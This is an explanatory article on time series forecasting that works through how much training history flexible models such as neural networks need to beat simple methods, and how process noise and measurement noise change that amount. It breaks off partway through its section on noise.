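# How much history learned forecasters need, and how noise changes which method generalises best

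## Forecasters, training histories and noise

Time series forecasting uses the past values of a quantity, such as monthly sales, hourly electricity demand or the daily level of a river, to estimate its future values. Some forecasting rules can be used as they are, but learned forecasters contain numbers that a program must first work out from past data. They range from formulas with one or two of these numbers to neural networks with hundreds of millions.

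Suppose a shop has 36 months of sales figures and wants a forecast for the next few months. The owner could use exponential smoothing, which is a weighted average of past sales, or train a small neural network on the same 36 numbers. The network can represent patterns that the average cannot, such as a January slump that follows only an unusually good December, but three Decembers may be too few to learn such a pattern. With several hundred months of data, the network might forecast better. If so, there is a crossover length somewhere in between, which is the history length at which the flexible model starts to forecast better than the simple one. The crossover length depends on the two methods, the process behind the sales, and the amount of noise.

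Noise is the part of the recorded values that no rule could predict from the past. It ranges from measurement errors to shocks that change how the process later develops, and not all kinds affect training in the same way.

### Turning one series into examples

Write the recorded values as $y_1, \dots, y_T$, where $T$ is the history length. A neural network trains on examples, each a set of inputs paired with the right answer, and a single series has to supply them all. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, describe the usual construction. Choose a look-back window of $p$ values. For each time $t$ after the first $p$, take the $p$ preceding values as inputs and $y_t$ as the answer:

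$$\mathbf{x}_t = (y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}, \dots, y_{t-p}), \qquad \text{target } y_t, \qquad t = p+1, \dots, T.$$

The first $p$ values have no complete window before them, so the series yields $T - p$ examples. With $T = 100$ and $p = 5$, the first example pairs values 1 to 5 with value 6, the next pairs values 2 to 6 with value 7, and the last pairs values 95 to 99 with value 100, giving 95 examples. With the same $p$, the shop gets 31 examples from its 36 months. For the window to reach the same month of the previous year, $p$ must be 12, which leaves 24 examples.

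These examples overlap heavily. Neighbouring examples share four of their five inputs, and a value from the middle of the series appears in six examples, once as the target and five times as an input. The examples are also dependent, because if a warm autumn raised sales for three months, the higher sales appear in every example that includes any of those months. As a result, 95 examples from one series usually carry less information than 95 independent examples would.

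All this concerns forecasts one step ahead. To forecast at a longer horizon (the number of steps ahead, $h$), a program can feed each forecast back in as an input for the next, or it can train directly on targets $h$ steps ahead, which leaves $h - 1$ fewer training examples than one-step targets do.

### The simple methods

Persistence, which forecasters also call the naive method, repeats the last value. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle:

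$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T \quad \text{(persistence)}, \qquad \hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m} \quad \text{(seasonal naive, } h \le m\text{)},$$

where $m$ is the number of observations in a cycle, 12 for monthly data. Neither estimates anything. For some processes they are nonetheless the best possible forecasts: persistence for a random walk, where each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step, and the seasonal naive method for the seasonal equivalent. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, reports that half of the forecasts across a number of businesses did not improve on persistence.

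Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running forecast and corrects it each period. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing* gives the rule as

$$S_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha) S_t = S_t + \alpha\,(y_t - S_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

where $S_{t+1}$ is the forecast of $y_{t+1}$. If the shop forecast 1,000 units, sold 1,100 and uses $\alpha = 0.3$, its next forecast is 1,030. Written out in full, the forecast is a weighted average of all past sales with weights 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, shrinking by 30% with each month of age. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives persistence. A very small $\alpha$ leaves the forecast close to its starting level, which the program has to estimate as well, so the method has two unknowns in all.

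Choosing $\alpha$ involves a trade-off between bias, the systematic error a method makes because its form is wrong, and variance, the error from reacting to chance variation in the data. *Exponential Smoothing*, a chapter of a university textbook, places the method between the historical mean, which has low variance but possibly high bias, and persistence, which has the reverse.

The autoregressive model of order $p$, or AR($p$), gives each value in the look-back window a weight of its own:

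$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. Fitting it means estimating $p + 1$ coefficients, six for a window of five. ARIMA extends the model by first replacing the series with its period-to-period changes, where that is needed to remove a trend, and by adding past forecast errors to the inputs.

Even methods like these can have too little history. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated monthly series from a seasonal version of exponential smoothing and gave 24 months of each to a program that searches the whole exponential smoothing family for the best fit. Although the true model was among the candidates, the program selected a seasonal form for none of the series, and its average error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive method. The true model has about sixteen quantities to estimate,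 including a level for each calendar month, and two cycles are too few to estimate them reliably. With 48 months, an automatic ARIMA program did recover the seasonal pattern in series from a seasonal ARIMA process. The shop's 36 months fall between the two lengths.

### The multilayer perceptron

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that passes its inputs through one or more layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. With one hidden layer of $k$ units it computes

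$$\hat{y}_t = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\, g\!\left(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ji}\, y_{t-i}\right), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the $p$ inputs, adds a constant (its bias term, unrelated to bias in the sense above) and passes the result through the S-shaped logistic function $g$. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' results. If $g$ were a straight line, the network would reduce to an AR($p$) model. Because $g$ is curved, the network can represent thresholds, saturation and effects that depend on one another, and with enough hidden units it can approximate practically any smooth relation between inputs and output.

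Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, used a network of this design on monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. They allowed up to five inputs and set the number of hidden units to twice the number of inputs plus one, so a network with five inputs had eleven hidden units. *An Introductory Study on Time Series Modeling and Forecasting* (2013) defines the number of parameters as the number of connections plus the number of bias terms. By that definition, the five-input network has 78 parameters: 55 connections from inputs to hidden units, 11 from hidden units to the output, and 12 bias terms.

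A history of 100 values supplies 95 examples for the network's 78 weights, or 1.2 per weight. The AR(5) model has nearly 16 per coefficient from the same data. The shop's history supplies only 31 examples for 78 weights, which is less than one per weight. A 12-month window lowers the ratio much further, because the same rule then gives 25 hidden units and 351 weights, with only 24 examples. Weight counts are a crude measure of a model's flexibility, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

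Authors often sort these methods into "statistical" and "machine learning". Januschowski, Callot and colleagues (2019), in *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods*, argue that the division is probably tribal and reflects no fundamental difference between the methods. AR($p$) supports their argument, since it appears in statistics textbooks and is also plain regression on the examples above. For the shop's question, how much a method has to estimate from the series at hand matters more. A data-light method, such as persistence or exponential smoothing, estimates few quantities or none. A data-hungry model is flexible and needs many training examples to forecast new data well.

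### Overfitting and regularisation

Training starts the network from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the training error, usually the average squared gap between output and target over the training examples. The shop needs a low error on future months, and a model that achieves this is said to generalise. The two errors can differ widely, and *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, warns that the size of a model's errors on its training data does not reliably indicate the size of its true forecast errors. The remedy is to withhold some data from training and test the model on it. Makridakis and colleagues withheld the last 18 months of every series. Doing the same would be hard for the shop, because 18 months is half of its data.

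Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training data, so that error on new data rises while training error falls. Suppose roadworks closed the shop's street during one of the three Marches in its sales history. In exponential smoothing, the bad month pulls the forecast down for a while, and then its influence fades. A network with 78 weights can reproduce the dip almost exactly by linking it to the pattern of the five preceding months, and it will then forecast another dip whenever a similar pattern occurs. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that a small sample may not be representative of the process behind it, and that a more flexible method is more prone to model the spurious part.

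Regularisation is the name for techniques that restrain the fit. A common one adds a penalty on large weights to the training error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight now pays only if it cuts the squared error by more than it adds to the second term. *Towards Energy Efficiency* (2013) used such a penalty, under its other name of weight decay, in training a network to forecast indoor temperature. When the weights are small, the sums inside the hidden units stay in the middle stretch of the logistic curve, where it is almost straight, so a heavily penalised MLP behaves much like an AR model. It still has its 78 weights but much less freedom to use them.

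In early stopping, the program sets aside some examples as a validation set, checks the error on them during training, and stops once that error no longer falls. Both the stopping point and the value of $\lambda$ generally have to be chosen using validation data, and a short history has few examples that can be held back from training.

### Measuring forecast error

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average error of a naive forecast over the training history. For a horizon of $H$ steps,

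$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \left|y_t - y_{t-m}\right|}.$$

The MASE measures forecast error relative to the seasonal naive method when $m = 12$ and relative to persistence when $m = 1$. If the shop's forecasts miss by 40 units on average and the seasonal naive method missed by 50 over the past three years, the MASE is 0.8. A value below one does not prove that the forecasts beat the naive method, because the denominator comes from the training months and the test months may have been easier to forecast. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct for this by dividing the MASE by the seasonal naive method's own MASE on the same test dates. The denominator also varies more when histories are short. With 24 months, it is calculated from only twelve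 differences. In one of the seasonal processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, it varied from series to series by about a third of its average with 24 months of history, compared with 9% with 200 months.

Older comparisons often report the symmetric mean absolute percentage error instead:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\left|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\left|y_{T+h}\right| + \left|\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}.$$

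Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%. When actual sales are zero, every forecast other than zero scores 200%, however close it came. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because percentage errors and several other measures break down on ordinary data that contain zeros or negative values.

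MASE can also mislead when many values are zero. Ebrahim and colleagues tested forecasts on simulated demand that was zero about 70% of the time. Forecasting zero for every month gave a lower MASE than any of the forecasting models they compared it with, even though a shop that used this forecast to order stock would run out.

### Four meanings of "more data"

In the plainest sense, a longer history means a larger $T$, which gives a learned forecaster more examples from which to estimate its rule.

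A longer look-back window raises $p$, the number of recent values that go into each forecast. Dai and colleagues illustrate the difference between window length and history length with an AR(1) process, in which the next value is a fixed multiple $\phi$ of the current one plus noise. The forecast needs only one value as input, but estimating $\phi$ can take many. At a fixed history length, a longer window also leaves fewer training examples. Lengthening the window from 5 to 24 in a history of 100 values reduces the examples from 95 to 76, while the MLP grows from 78 weights to 1,275 if its hidden units are set to twice the inputs plus one.

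Training on related series adds examples without lengthening any single history. If the shop belongs to a chain of 40 branches, each with 36 months of sales, one network trained on all of them has 1,240 examples instead of 31. In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call such a model global and a model trained on a single series local. The extra examples help only to the extent that the branches' sales behave alike.

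The series in a larger pretraining collection need not be related to the shop. A pretrained forecaster trains on many real or simulated series, and users then apply it to a new one with little or no further training. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, trained on more than a trillion time points. According to *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), when such a model forecasts a new series without further training, it conditions on that series' history and does not change its parameters. The shop's 36 months would then be used only as input, and there would be no distinction between history and look-back window.

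Further training on the target series restores the distinction between training history and input window. Dai and colleagues ran an earlier model, TimesFM 2.5, on 23 forecasting tasks with an input window of either 96 or 512 recent values. The released model's scaled error was 0.24 higher with the short window than with the long one. After further training on each task's own history, the difference was 0.08, so a long training history made up for much of what the short window left out.

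## Why flexible models need more history, and how noise raises the amount

A flexible model forecasts better than a simple one once it has enough history for its estimation error to fall below the error the simple model makes by missing part of the signal. For linear models, both errors have simple formulas, and setting them equal gives the crossover length. Neural networks are harder to analyse, so the theory gives only a rougher estimate of that length.

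### Noise, bias and variance

Write the next value as $y = f(\mathbf{x}) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the best possible rule for the inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A program estimates a rule $\hat f$ from one history. With different luck, the same process would have produced another history and so another $\hat f$. Averaging over all these possible histories, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, divide the expected squared error into three parts:

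$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(\mathbf{x}))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(\mathbf{x})-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(\mathbf{x})]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{x})-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(\mathbf{x})])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

No method can reduce the part of forecast error that comes from noise. Bias is the distance between the best rule and the average of the fitted rules, and variance measures how widely the fitted rules scatter around that average.

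One example is the nearest-neighbours method, which finds the $k$ past cases most similar to the present one and averages what followed them. Its variance is $\sigma^2/k$. With $k = 1$, the shop's forecast would copy the month that followed the most similar stretch of months, including all of that month's noise. With $k = 10$, the variance falls to a tenth, but the shop has only 31 examples, so the ten nearest will include some that are not very similar. The bias therefore tends to grow with $k$.

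*Prediction of long memory processes on same-realisation* (2007) applies the same division to an autoregression that uses only the last $k$ values of a series, even though the series depends on its distant past. The forecast error has three parts: the unpredictable next shock, the loss from ignoring older values, and the error in the estimated coefficients. Adding lags reduces the loss from ignored values but increases the coefficient error.

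### The cost of estimating coefficients

Suppose that a linear model with $p$ coefficients contains the true rule, so that it has no bias, and that a program fits it by least squares to $T$ examples. (A series of length $T$ yields slightly fewer examples than that, but the difference rarely matters here.) Course notes from the University of Toronto derive the average squared error for new outcomes at the training inputs:

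$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{T}\right).$$

The extra term $\sigma^2 p/T$ comes from estimating the coefficients. The noise in the $T$ targets is a vector in $T$-dimensional space, and its squared component in each direction has expected value $\sigma^2$. The model can adjust its fitted values in only $p$ of those directions. Least squares fits all the noise in them, an expected total of $\sigma^2 p$, or $\sigma^2 p/T$ per fitted value. Fitting this noise raises the expected test error by $\sigma^2 p/T$ and lowers the expected training error by the same amount, so the expected gap between them is $2\sigma^2 p/T$. For the AR(5) model, with six coefficients and 95 examples, estimation adds about 6% to the noise variance. With the shop's 31 examples, it adds 19%.

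Noise therefore does harm twice. It sets a floor under the error of every method, and it multiplies the cost of each estimated coefficient.

The formula $\sigma^2 p/T$ underestimates the added error when $T$ is close to $p$, because real forecasts start from inputs that were not in the training data. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that no estimation method can guarantee an added error below $\sigma^2 p/(T-p+1)$ across all linear rules. Suppose the shop extends its AR(5) model with the squares and pairwise products of the five inputs, which makes 21 coefficients. With 31 examples, the formula gives $0.68\sigma^2$, but Mourtada's bound is $1.9\sigma^2$, which would bring the total error to nearly three times the noise variance.

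These derivations treat the examples as independent, but an autoregression forecasts the same series that supplied its training data. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* cautions that results for independent series do not automatically carry over to this case, though it finds the same added error, $\sigma^2 k/T$ for $k$ lags. With one lag, the estimate of the coefficient $\phi$ has a variance of about $(1-\phi^2)/T$. The forecast multiplies the error in $\phi$ by the latest value of the series, whose variance is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$. The product of the two variances is about $\sigma^2/T$, whatever the value of $\phi$.

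### The crossover length

Leaving an input out of a regression avoids the error from estimating its coefficient. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) shows that a regression without some of the true predictors can forecast better than the true model. This happens when the data are very noisy, the omitted effects are small, the sample is small, or the omitted inputs vary little.

The extreme case is to leave out every input and always forecast the mean. Let $V$ be the variance of the series and $R^2$ the signal share, the fraction of that variance which the best rule could predict. The noise variance is then $\sigma^2 = (1-R^2)V$. If the mean is known, forecasting it gives an expected squared error of $V$. The $p$-coefficient model has an error of $(1-R^2)V(1+p/T)$. The two are equal when

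$$(1-R^2)\left(1+\frac{p}{T}\right) = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad T^* \approx \frac{p\,(1-R^2)}{R^2}.$$

With fewer than $T^*$ examples, the mean forecasts better, even though the other model is the true one. Since $(1-R^2)/R^2$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, $T^*$ doubles if the noise variance doubles while the signal stays the same, and quadruples if the noise's standard deviation doubles.

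| Estimated coefficients | $R^2 = 0.5$ | $R^2 = 0.05$ | $R^2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $p = 1$ | 1 | 19 | 99 |
| $p = 10$ | 10 | 190 | 990 |
| $p = 78$ | 78 | 1,482 | 7,722 |

With monthly data, 190 examples take almost 16 years to collect and 7,722 take more than 640 years. Noise matters as much as model size. Estimating one coefficient at a signal share of 0.01 takes more history than estimating ten at 0.5.

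The first column is too low for the larger models because $T^*$ equals $p$ there, and the simple formula for estimation error is inaccurate at that point. Mourtada's bound gives $p/R^2 - 1$ instead, which raises the entries for 10 and 78 coefficients to 19 and 155. The other columns hardly change.

The calculation also assumes that the process does not change over time, that the noise has a constant variance and is unrelated to the inputs, and that the program fits the coefficients without regularisation. The flexible model must also contain the true rule. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) points out that a wrongly specified model may never reach the best possible performance, however large the sample. In a random walk, persistence is already the best forecast, so there is no crossover.

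The mean is also a weak competitor. Most simple forecasting methods capture some of the signal, and then only the additional signal counts in the flexible model's favour. Suppose the simple method estimates $q$ coefficients and predicts a share $R_s^2$ of the variance. Treating the signal it misses as extra noise, the same argument gives

$$T^* \approx \frac{p\,(1-R^2) - q\,(1-R_s^2)}{R^2 - R_s^2}.$$

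If an AR model with one lag predicts 45% of the variance and a ten-coefficient model could predict 50%, the crossover length is 89 examples, compared with 10 in the table. With 78 coefficients, it is 769 examples. Even in a series with little noise, a flexible model may need a long history to beat a simple method that already does well.

### Why 78 weights overstate a network's flexibility

The last row of the table uses the number of weights in the small MLP with five inputs and eleven hidden units. But 1,482 can't be taken as that network's crossover length, because an MLP is not linear in its weights and different sets of weights can produce the same forecasts. Training may also stop well before the network fits the data as closely as its weights allow.

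Statisticians have a better measure for regularised models, the degrees of freedom, or effective number of parameters. Tibshirani and Wasserman define it as

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\hat y_i$ is the fitted value for example $i$. The covariance measures how far each fitted value follows the noise in its own target. A model that reproduces every target exactly has $n$ degrees of freedom, the sample mean has one, and least squares with $p$ coefficients has $p$. Nearest neighbours has $n/k$. Putting $n/k$ in place of $p$ in the cost formula gives $\sigma^2/k$, which is exactly the variance of that method.

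Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, has fewer than $p$ degrees of freedom. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, in the form given earlier, halves every coefficient and reduces the degrees of freedom from 78 to 39. This shrinkage lowers the variance, but it creates a serious bias if the true coefficients are large.

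The same trade-off applies to a network. A heavily penalised MLP with five inputs behaves much like an AR(5) model, so its effective number of parameters is nearer to six than to 78. At a signal share of 0.05, its crossover length against the mean would be about a hundred examples. But it would miss most of the thresholds and interactions that an AR model misses, and capturing those was the reason to use a network. With a lighter penalty, the network can capture more of them but needs more data.

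### Nonlinear rules

*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) estimates how many examples a network needs if it uses its full flexibility to sort inputs into two classes, such as months in which sales will rise and months in which they will fall. Let $W$ be the number of weights and $\epsilon$ the fraction of future cases that the user is willing to see misclassified. If the network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, and there are on the order of $W/\epsilon$ of them (times a logarithmic factor), it will almost certainly classify a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of future cases correctly.

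Baum and Haussler also proved that, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any training method given fewer than the order of $W/\epsilon$ random examples will fail a fixed fraction of the time on some distributions of examples. If we ignore the constants, a network with 78 weights and a tolerated error of 10% needs about 780 examples, or 65 years of monthly data.

The converse concerns the hardest distributions, and real series may be easier. Later theorists derived bounds from the size of the weights instead of their number, which helps explain how a network can sometimes generalise with more weights than examples.

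Noise raises the amount of history needed. The guarantee requires the network to fit nearly all of its training examples, and noisy outcomes may make that impossible for any network of that size. The standard worst-case guarantees then require examples in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error above the best achievable, so halving that error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

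A network of fixed size can also represent only so much. If the true rule could be any smooth function, the model has to become more flexible as data accumulate, and the number of inputs becomes very important. Nearest neighbours again makes the reason clear. Suppose there are $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the true rule changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Among $T$ evenly spread examples, the nearest $k$ lie within a distance of about $(k/T)^{1/d}$. Apart from the irreducible noise, the squared error is therefore roughly

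$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + L^2\left(\frac{k}{T}\right)^{2/d}.$$

Choosing the best $k$ makes the error proportional to $(\sigma^2/T)^{2/(d+2)}$. Halving the error then takes 2.8 times as much data with one input, 11 times as much with five, and 128 times as much with twelve. A linear model needs twice as much data, however many inputs it has.

In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved that no method can improve on these rates if all we know about the rule is that it is smooth. Smoother rules are easier to learn. If the slope also changes gradually, the factor falls from 11 to about 5 for five inputs, and from 128 to 16 for twelve. A rule that depends on only two of the twelve inputs is easier still, if the method can identify those two.

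Noise variance and history length enter this formula only as the ratio $\sigma^2/T$, as they do in the linear case, so if the noise variance doubles, the history has to double to keep the estimation error the same.

### What dependence does to the count

A common adjustment for the dependence between neighbouring values replaces the history length with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For an AR(1) process in which neighbouring values have correlation $\rho$, Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, use

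$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

A series of 4,096 values counts as 2,731 independent values when $\rho = 0.2$ and as 455 when $\rho = 0.8$. At $\rho = 0.8$, the shop's 36 months would count as four.

That figure is right for estimating the average level of sales, which is where the formula comes from, but it can be far too pessimistic for estimating a forecasting rule. In the one-lag calculation above, estimating $\phi$ added $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error for any value of $\phi$, so 36 months counted as 36 examples. Strong dependence also makes a series easier to forecast. The signal share of an AR(1) process is $\phi^2$, so the crossover length against a known mean is 24 examples at $\phi = 0.2$ and less than one at $\phi = 0.8$.

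Gahtan and Bronstein's experiment fits this reading. They trained temporal convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input window, on simulated AR(1) series with matched effective sample sizes. At an effective size of 2,000, the gap between test and training error averaged 0.018 for $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.074 for $\rho = 0.2$. They suggest that the networks can exploit the regularities in strongly dependent data. But matching the effective sizes took 18,000 recorded values for $\rho = 0.8$ and only 3,000 for $\rho = 0.2$. If the gap depends on the raw count, six times as much data should shrink it about sixfold, and it shrank about fourfold. The difference is also less certain than their reported p-value of under 0.001 implies. With twelve runs in each group and standard deviations of 0.036 and 0.081, a t-test gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05.

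Theorists have long handled dependence cautiously by cutting the series into blocks and basing the guarantee on one example per block. The blocks are long enough that the first examples of successive blocks are almost independent. In one calculation by Gahtan and Bronstein, about 18,000 examples with $\rho = 0.8$ and a window of 32 values yield about 230 usable ones. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that this is a worst case, because dividing the sample size by the block length would be appropriate if the series repeated each value exactly for the length of a block.

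Newer results reduce the penalty. In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) showed that if the model contains the true rule and each shock is unpredictable from the past, the error of least squares falls at the same rate as with independent examples after an initial burn-in period. For a broad range of model classes, Ziemann and colleagues then dropped the requirement that the model contain the true rule. Slow-fading dependence affects only a smaller error term, which shrinks faster than the main one as data accumulate. The main term can still be larger if the model's errors are correlated over time, as they will be if the model misses a slow-moving pattern.

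For one-hidden-layer networks, Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, obtained a more conservative guarantee. The excess error shrinks at the rate familiar from independent data, roughly $\sqrt{(d \log n)/n}$ for $d$ inputs, but $n$ is an effective sample size and not $T$. How much smaller it is depends on how quickly dependence fades. If their measure of dependence at a distance of $l$ steps falls as $l^{-\zeta}$, with $\zeta > 4$, then

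$$n \approx T^{\,(\zeta-4)/(\zeta+2)}.$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ this gives 100 when $\zeta = 10$ and 1,000 when $\zeta = 22$. The number of inputs matters much less here than in the nearest-neighbours calculation because the guarantee compares the trained network with the best network of the same size. Any bias of that best network adds further error.

The shop cannot rely on the more favourable guarantees, because its 36 months of history may well fall within the burn-in, where they do not yet apply.

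### Minimum lengths in practice

Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, worked out the bare minimum number of observations for three common types of seasonal model. For seasonal exponential smoothing, the textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives their figures as 17 monthly or 9 quarterly observations. With a cycle of $m$ periods, the method has three smoothing constants, a starting level, a starting trend and $m-1$ free seasonal effects. That makes $m+4$ quantities, or 16 for monthly data and 8 for quarterly data, and the minimum is one observation more.

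Such a minimum only makes the calculation possible. In a history of 17 months, five calendar months occur twice and the other seven only once, so most calendar months have no second observation to help average out the noise. Hyndman and Kostenko themselves say that meeting the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates of the seasonal pattern, and that how much more data is needed depends on the noise. Simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues support this. With 24 months of history, seven more than the minimum, automatic exponential smoothing did much worse than repeating the previous year's values.

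As a rough calculation, suppose random variation in the shop's monthly sales has a standard deviation of 100 units and is independent from month to month. The average of three Januaries then has a standard error of $100/\sqrt{3}$, or 58 units. If a typical January is 40 units below the rest of the year, three years of data cannot reliably show the difference, and halving the standard error to 29 would take twelve years. If the standard deviation were 10 units, three years would be plenty. *Know your time series* adds that with too little data, forecasters are much more likely to find a seasonal pattern that does not exist than to miss a real one.

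The minimum sample sizes set by software have the same weakness. SAS's *Data Requirements* sets the minimum for an autoregression with 13 lags and a linear trend at 15 observations, one for each coefficient, and warns that results may be poor without many more.

The most popular rule is to have at least 30 observations before fitting an ARIMA model. Rob Hyndman rejects it in *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, because the number needed depends on how many parameters the model has and how much randomness is in the data. The table above supports him, since at a signal share of 0.05, 30 examples are more than enough for one coefficient, but ten coefficients need 190.

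Hyndman also notes that a seasonal pattern usually uses $m-1$ degrees of freedom, or eleven for monthly data. A forecaster can avoid using most of them by describing the pattern with a few sine and cosine waves. One pair requires two coefficients but can represent only a smooth rise and fall over the year. A sharp January slump would need more pairs.

Hyndman recommends testing the model on withheld data rather than setting a fixed minimum number of observations. When the series is too short for that, he uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which estimates forecast performance from the training error plus a penalty for each parameter. For a model with normally distributed errors, an extra parameter is worth including if it cuts the squared training error by a fraction of about $2/T$, where $T$ is the number of observations. The required cut is about 10% with 20 observations and 1% with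 200. *Forecasting very short time series*, a textbook section, makes the same case but recommends AICc, a corrected version with a stricter penalty for short series.

Both texts describe an automatic ARIMA program choosing models for the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, an early forecasting contest. The textbook reports that 54 models had no estimated parameters, 73 had one, 15 had two, and 2 had three. The blog reports 32 with none and 95 with one, perhaps because it used a different version of the software. Either way, 127 of the 144 models had at most one parameter. The program's selection criterion penalises every parameter, so this is evidence of how strict the penalty is on short series. A fair test of the models would need their errors on later data.

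## What different kinds of noise do to training

A time series can contain two kinds of noise. Process noise consists of shocks that affect the process itself, including its later values. Observation noise is measurement error, which changes the recorded value but not what happens next. If a festival brings the shop new customers and some of them keep coming back, the festival is process noise. If a clerk types 1,010 instead of 1,100, that month's record is wrong, but the next month's sales are unaffected. Larger measurement errors make a forecasting rule harder to learn and change which inputs and which simple methods work best, while larger shocks do not necessarily make the rule harder to learn.

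The boundary between process noise and observation noise depends on how often someone takes a measurement. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, count any influence that has faded by the next measurement as observation noise, even if it was real. A snack may affect a person's concentration for several minutes, which makes it process noise in a minute-by-minute record and observation noise in a daily one. For each of eight women, they attributed roughly 30% to 50% of the variance in daily mood to measurement error. Macroeconomic data contain both kinds of noise. Moody (1995), in *Economic Forecasting*, traces it partly to forces that nobody observes and partly to the surveys behind the figures.

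### Why larger shocks need not matter

Take an AR(1) process with mean zero, $x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Least squares estimates its coefficient as

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\sum_t x_t\,x_{t-1}}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}.$$

If every shock is ten times as large, every value of the series is ten times as large too. The numerator and the denominator both grow a hundredfold, and $\hat\phi$ stays the same. The errors of the AR model, of persistence and of the mean all grow tenfold, so their ranking does not change. Neither does the crossover length, because the signal share is still $\phi^2$. Volatile sales are therefore not in themselves a reason to prefer a simple method. (A weight penalty of fixed strength does depend on the units, which is one reason to rescale a series before training a network on it.)

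Process noise also supplies the variation that a program learns from. Without shocks, an AR(1) process with $\phi$ between 0 and 1 would move towards its mean and stay there, so the program would learn almost nothing from further months of data.

In a nonlinear process, the size of the shocks matters, and larger ones can help. Suppose the shop's storeroom limits sales to 1,500 units a month. If demand stays between 900 and 1,100 units, a model can't learn this limit from the sales history, however long it is. If demand sometimes reaches 1,600, a flexible model has some chance of learning where sales level off.

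### How measurement error hides a pattern

Let the recorded value be $y_t = x_t + \omega_t$, where $x_t$ follows the AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.9$ and $\omega_t$ is observation noise with the same variance as $x_t$. Because the noise is independent from one step to the next, it doesn't change the covariance between neighbouring values, but it doubles the variance, so their correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.45. In general, if observation noise makes up a share $\lambda$ of the recorded variance, a regression on the last value gives a coefficient of about $(1-\lambda)\phi$, even with a longer history.

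| | Without observation noise | With observation noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation of neighbouring values | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Signal share, using the last value only | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Examples needed per coefficient to beat the mean | 0.23 | 3.9 |

The last row is $(1-R^2)/R^2$, and it rises about 17-fold, although the noise only doubled the variance.

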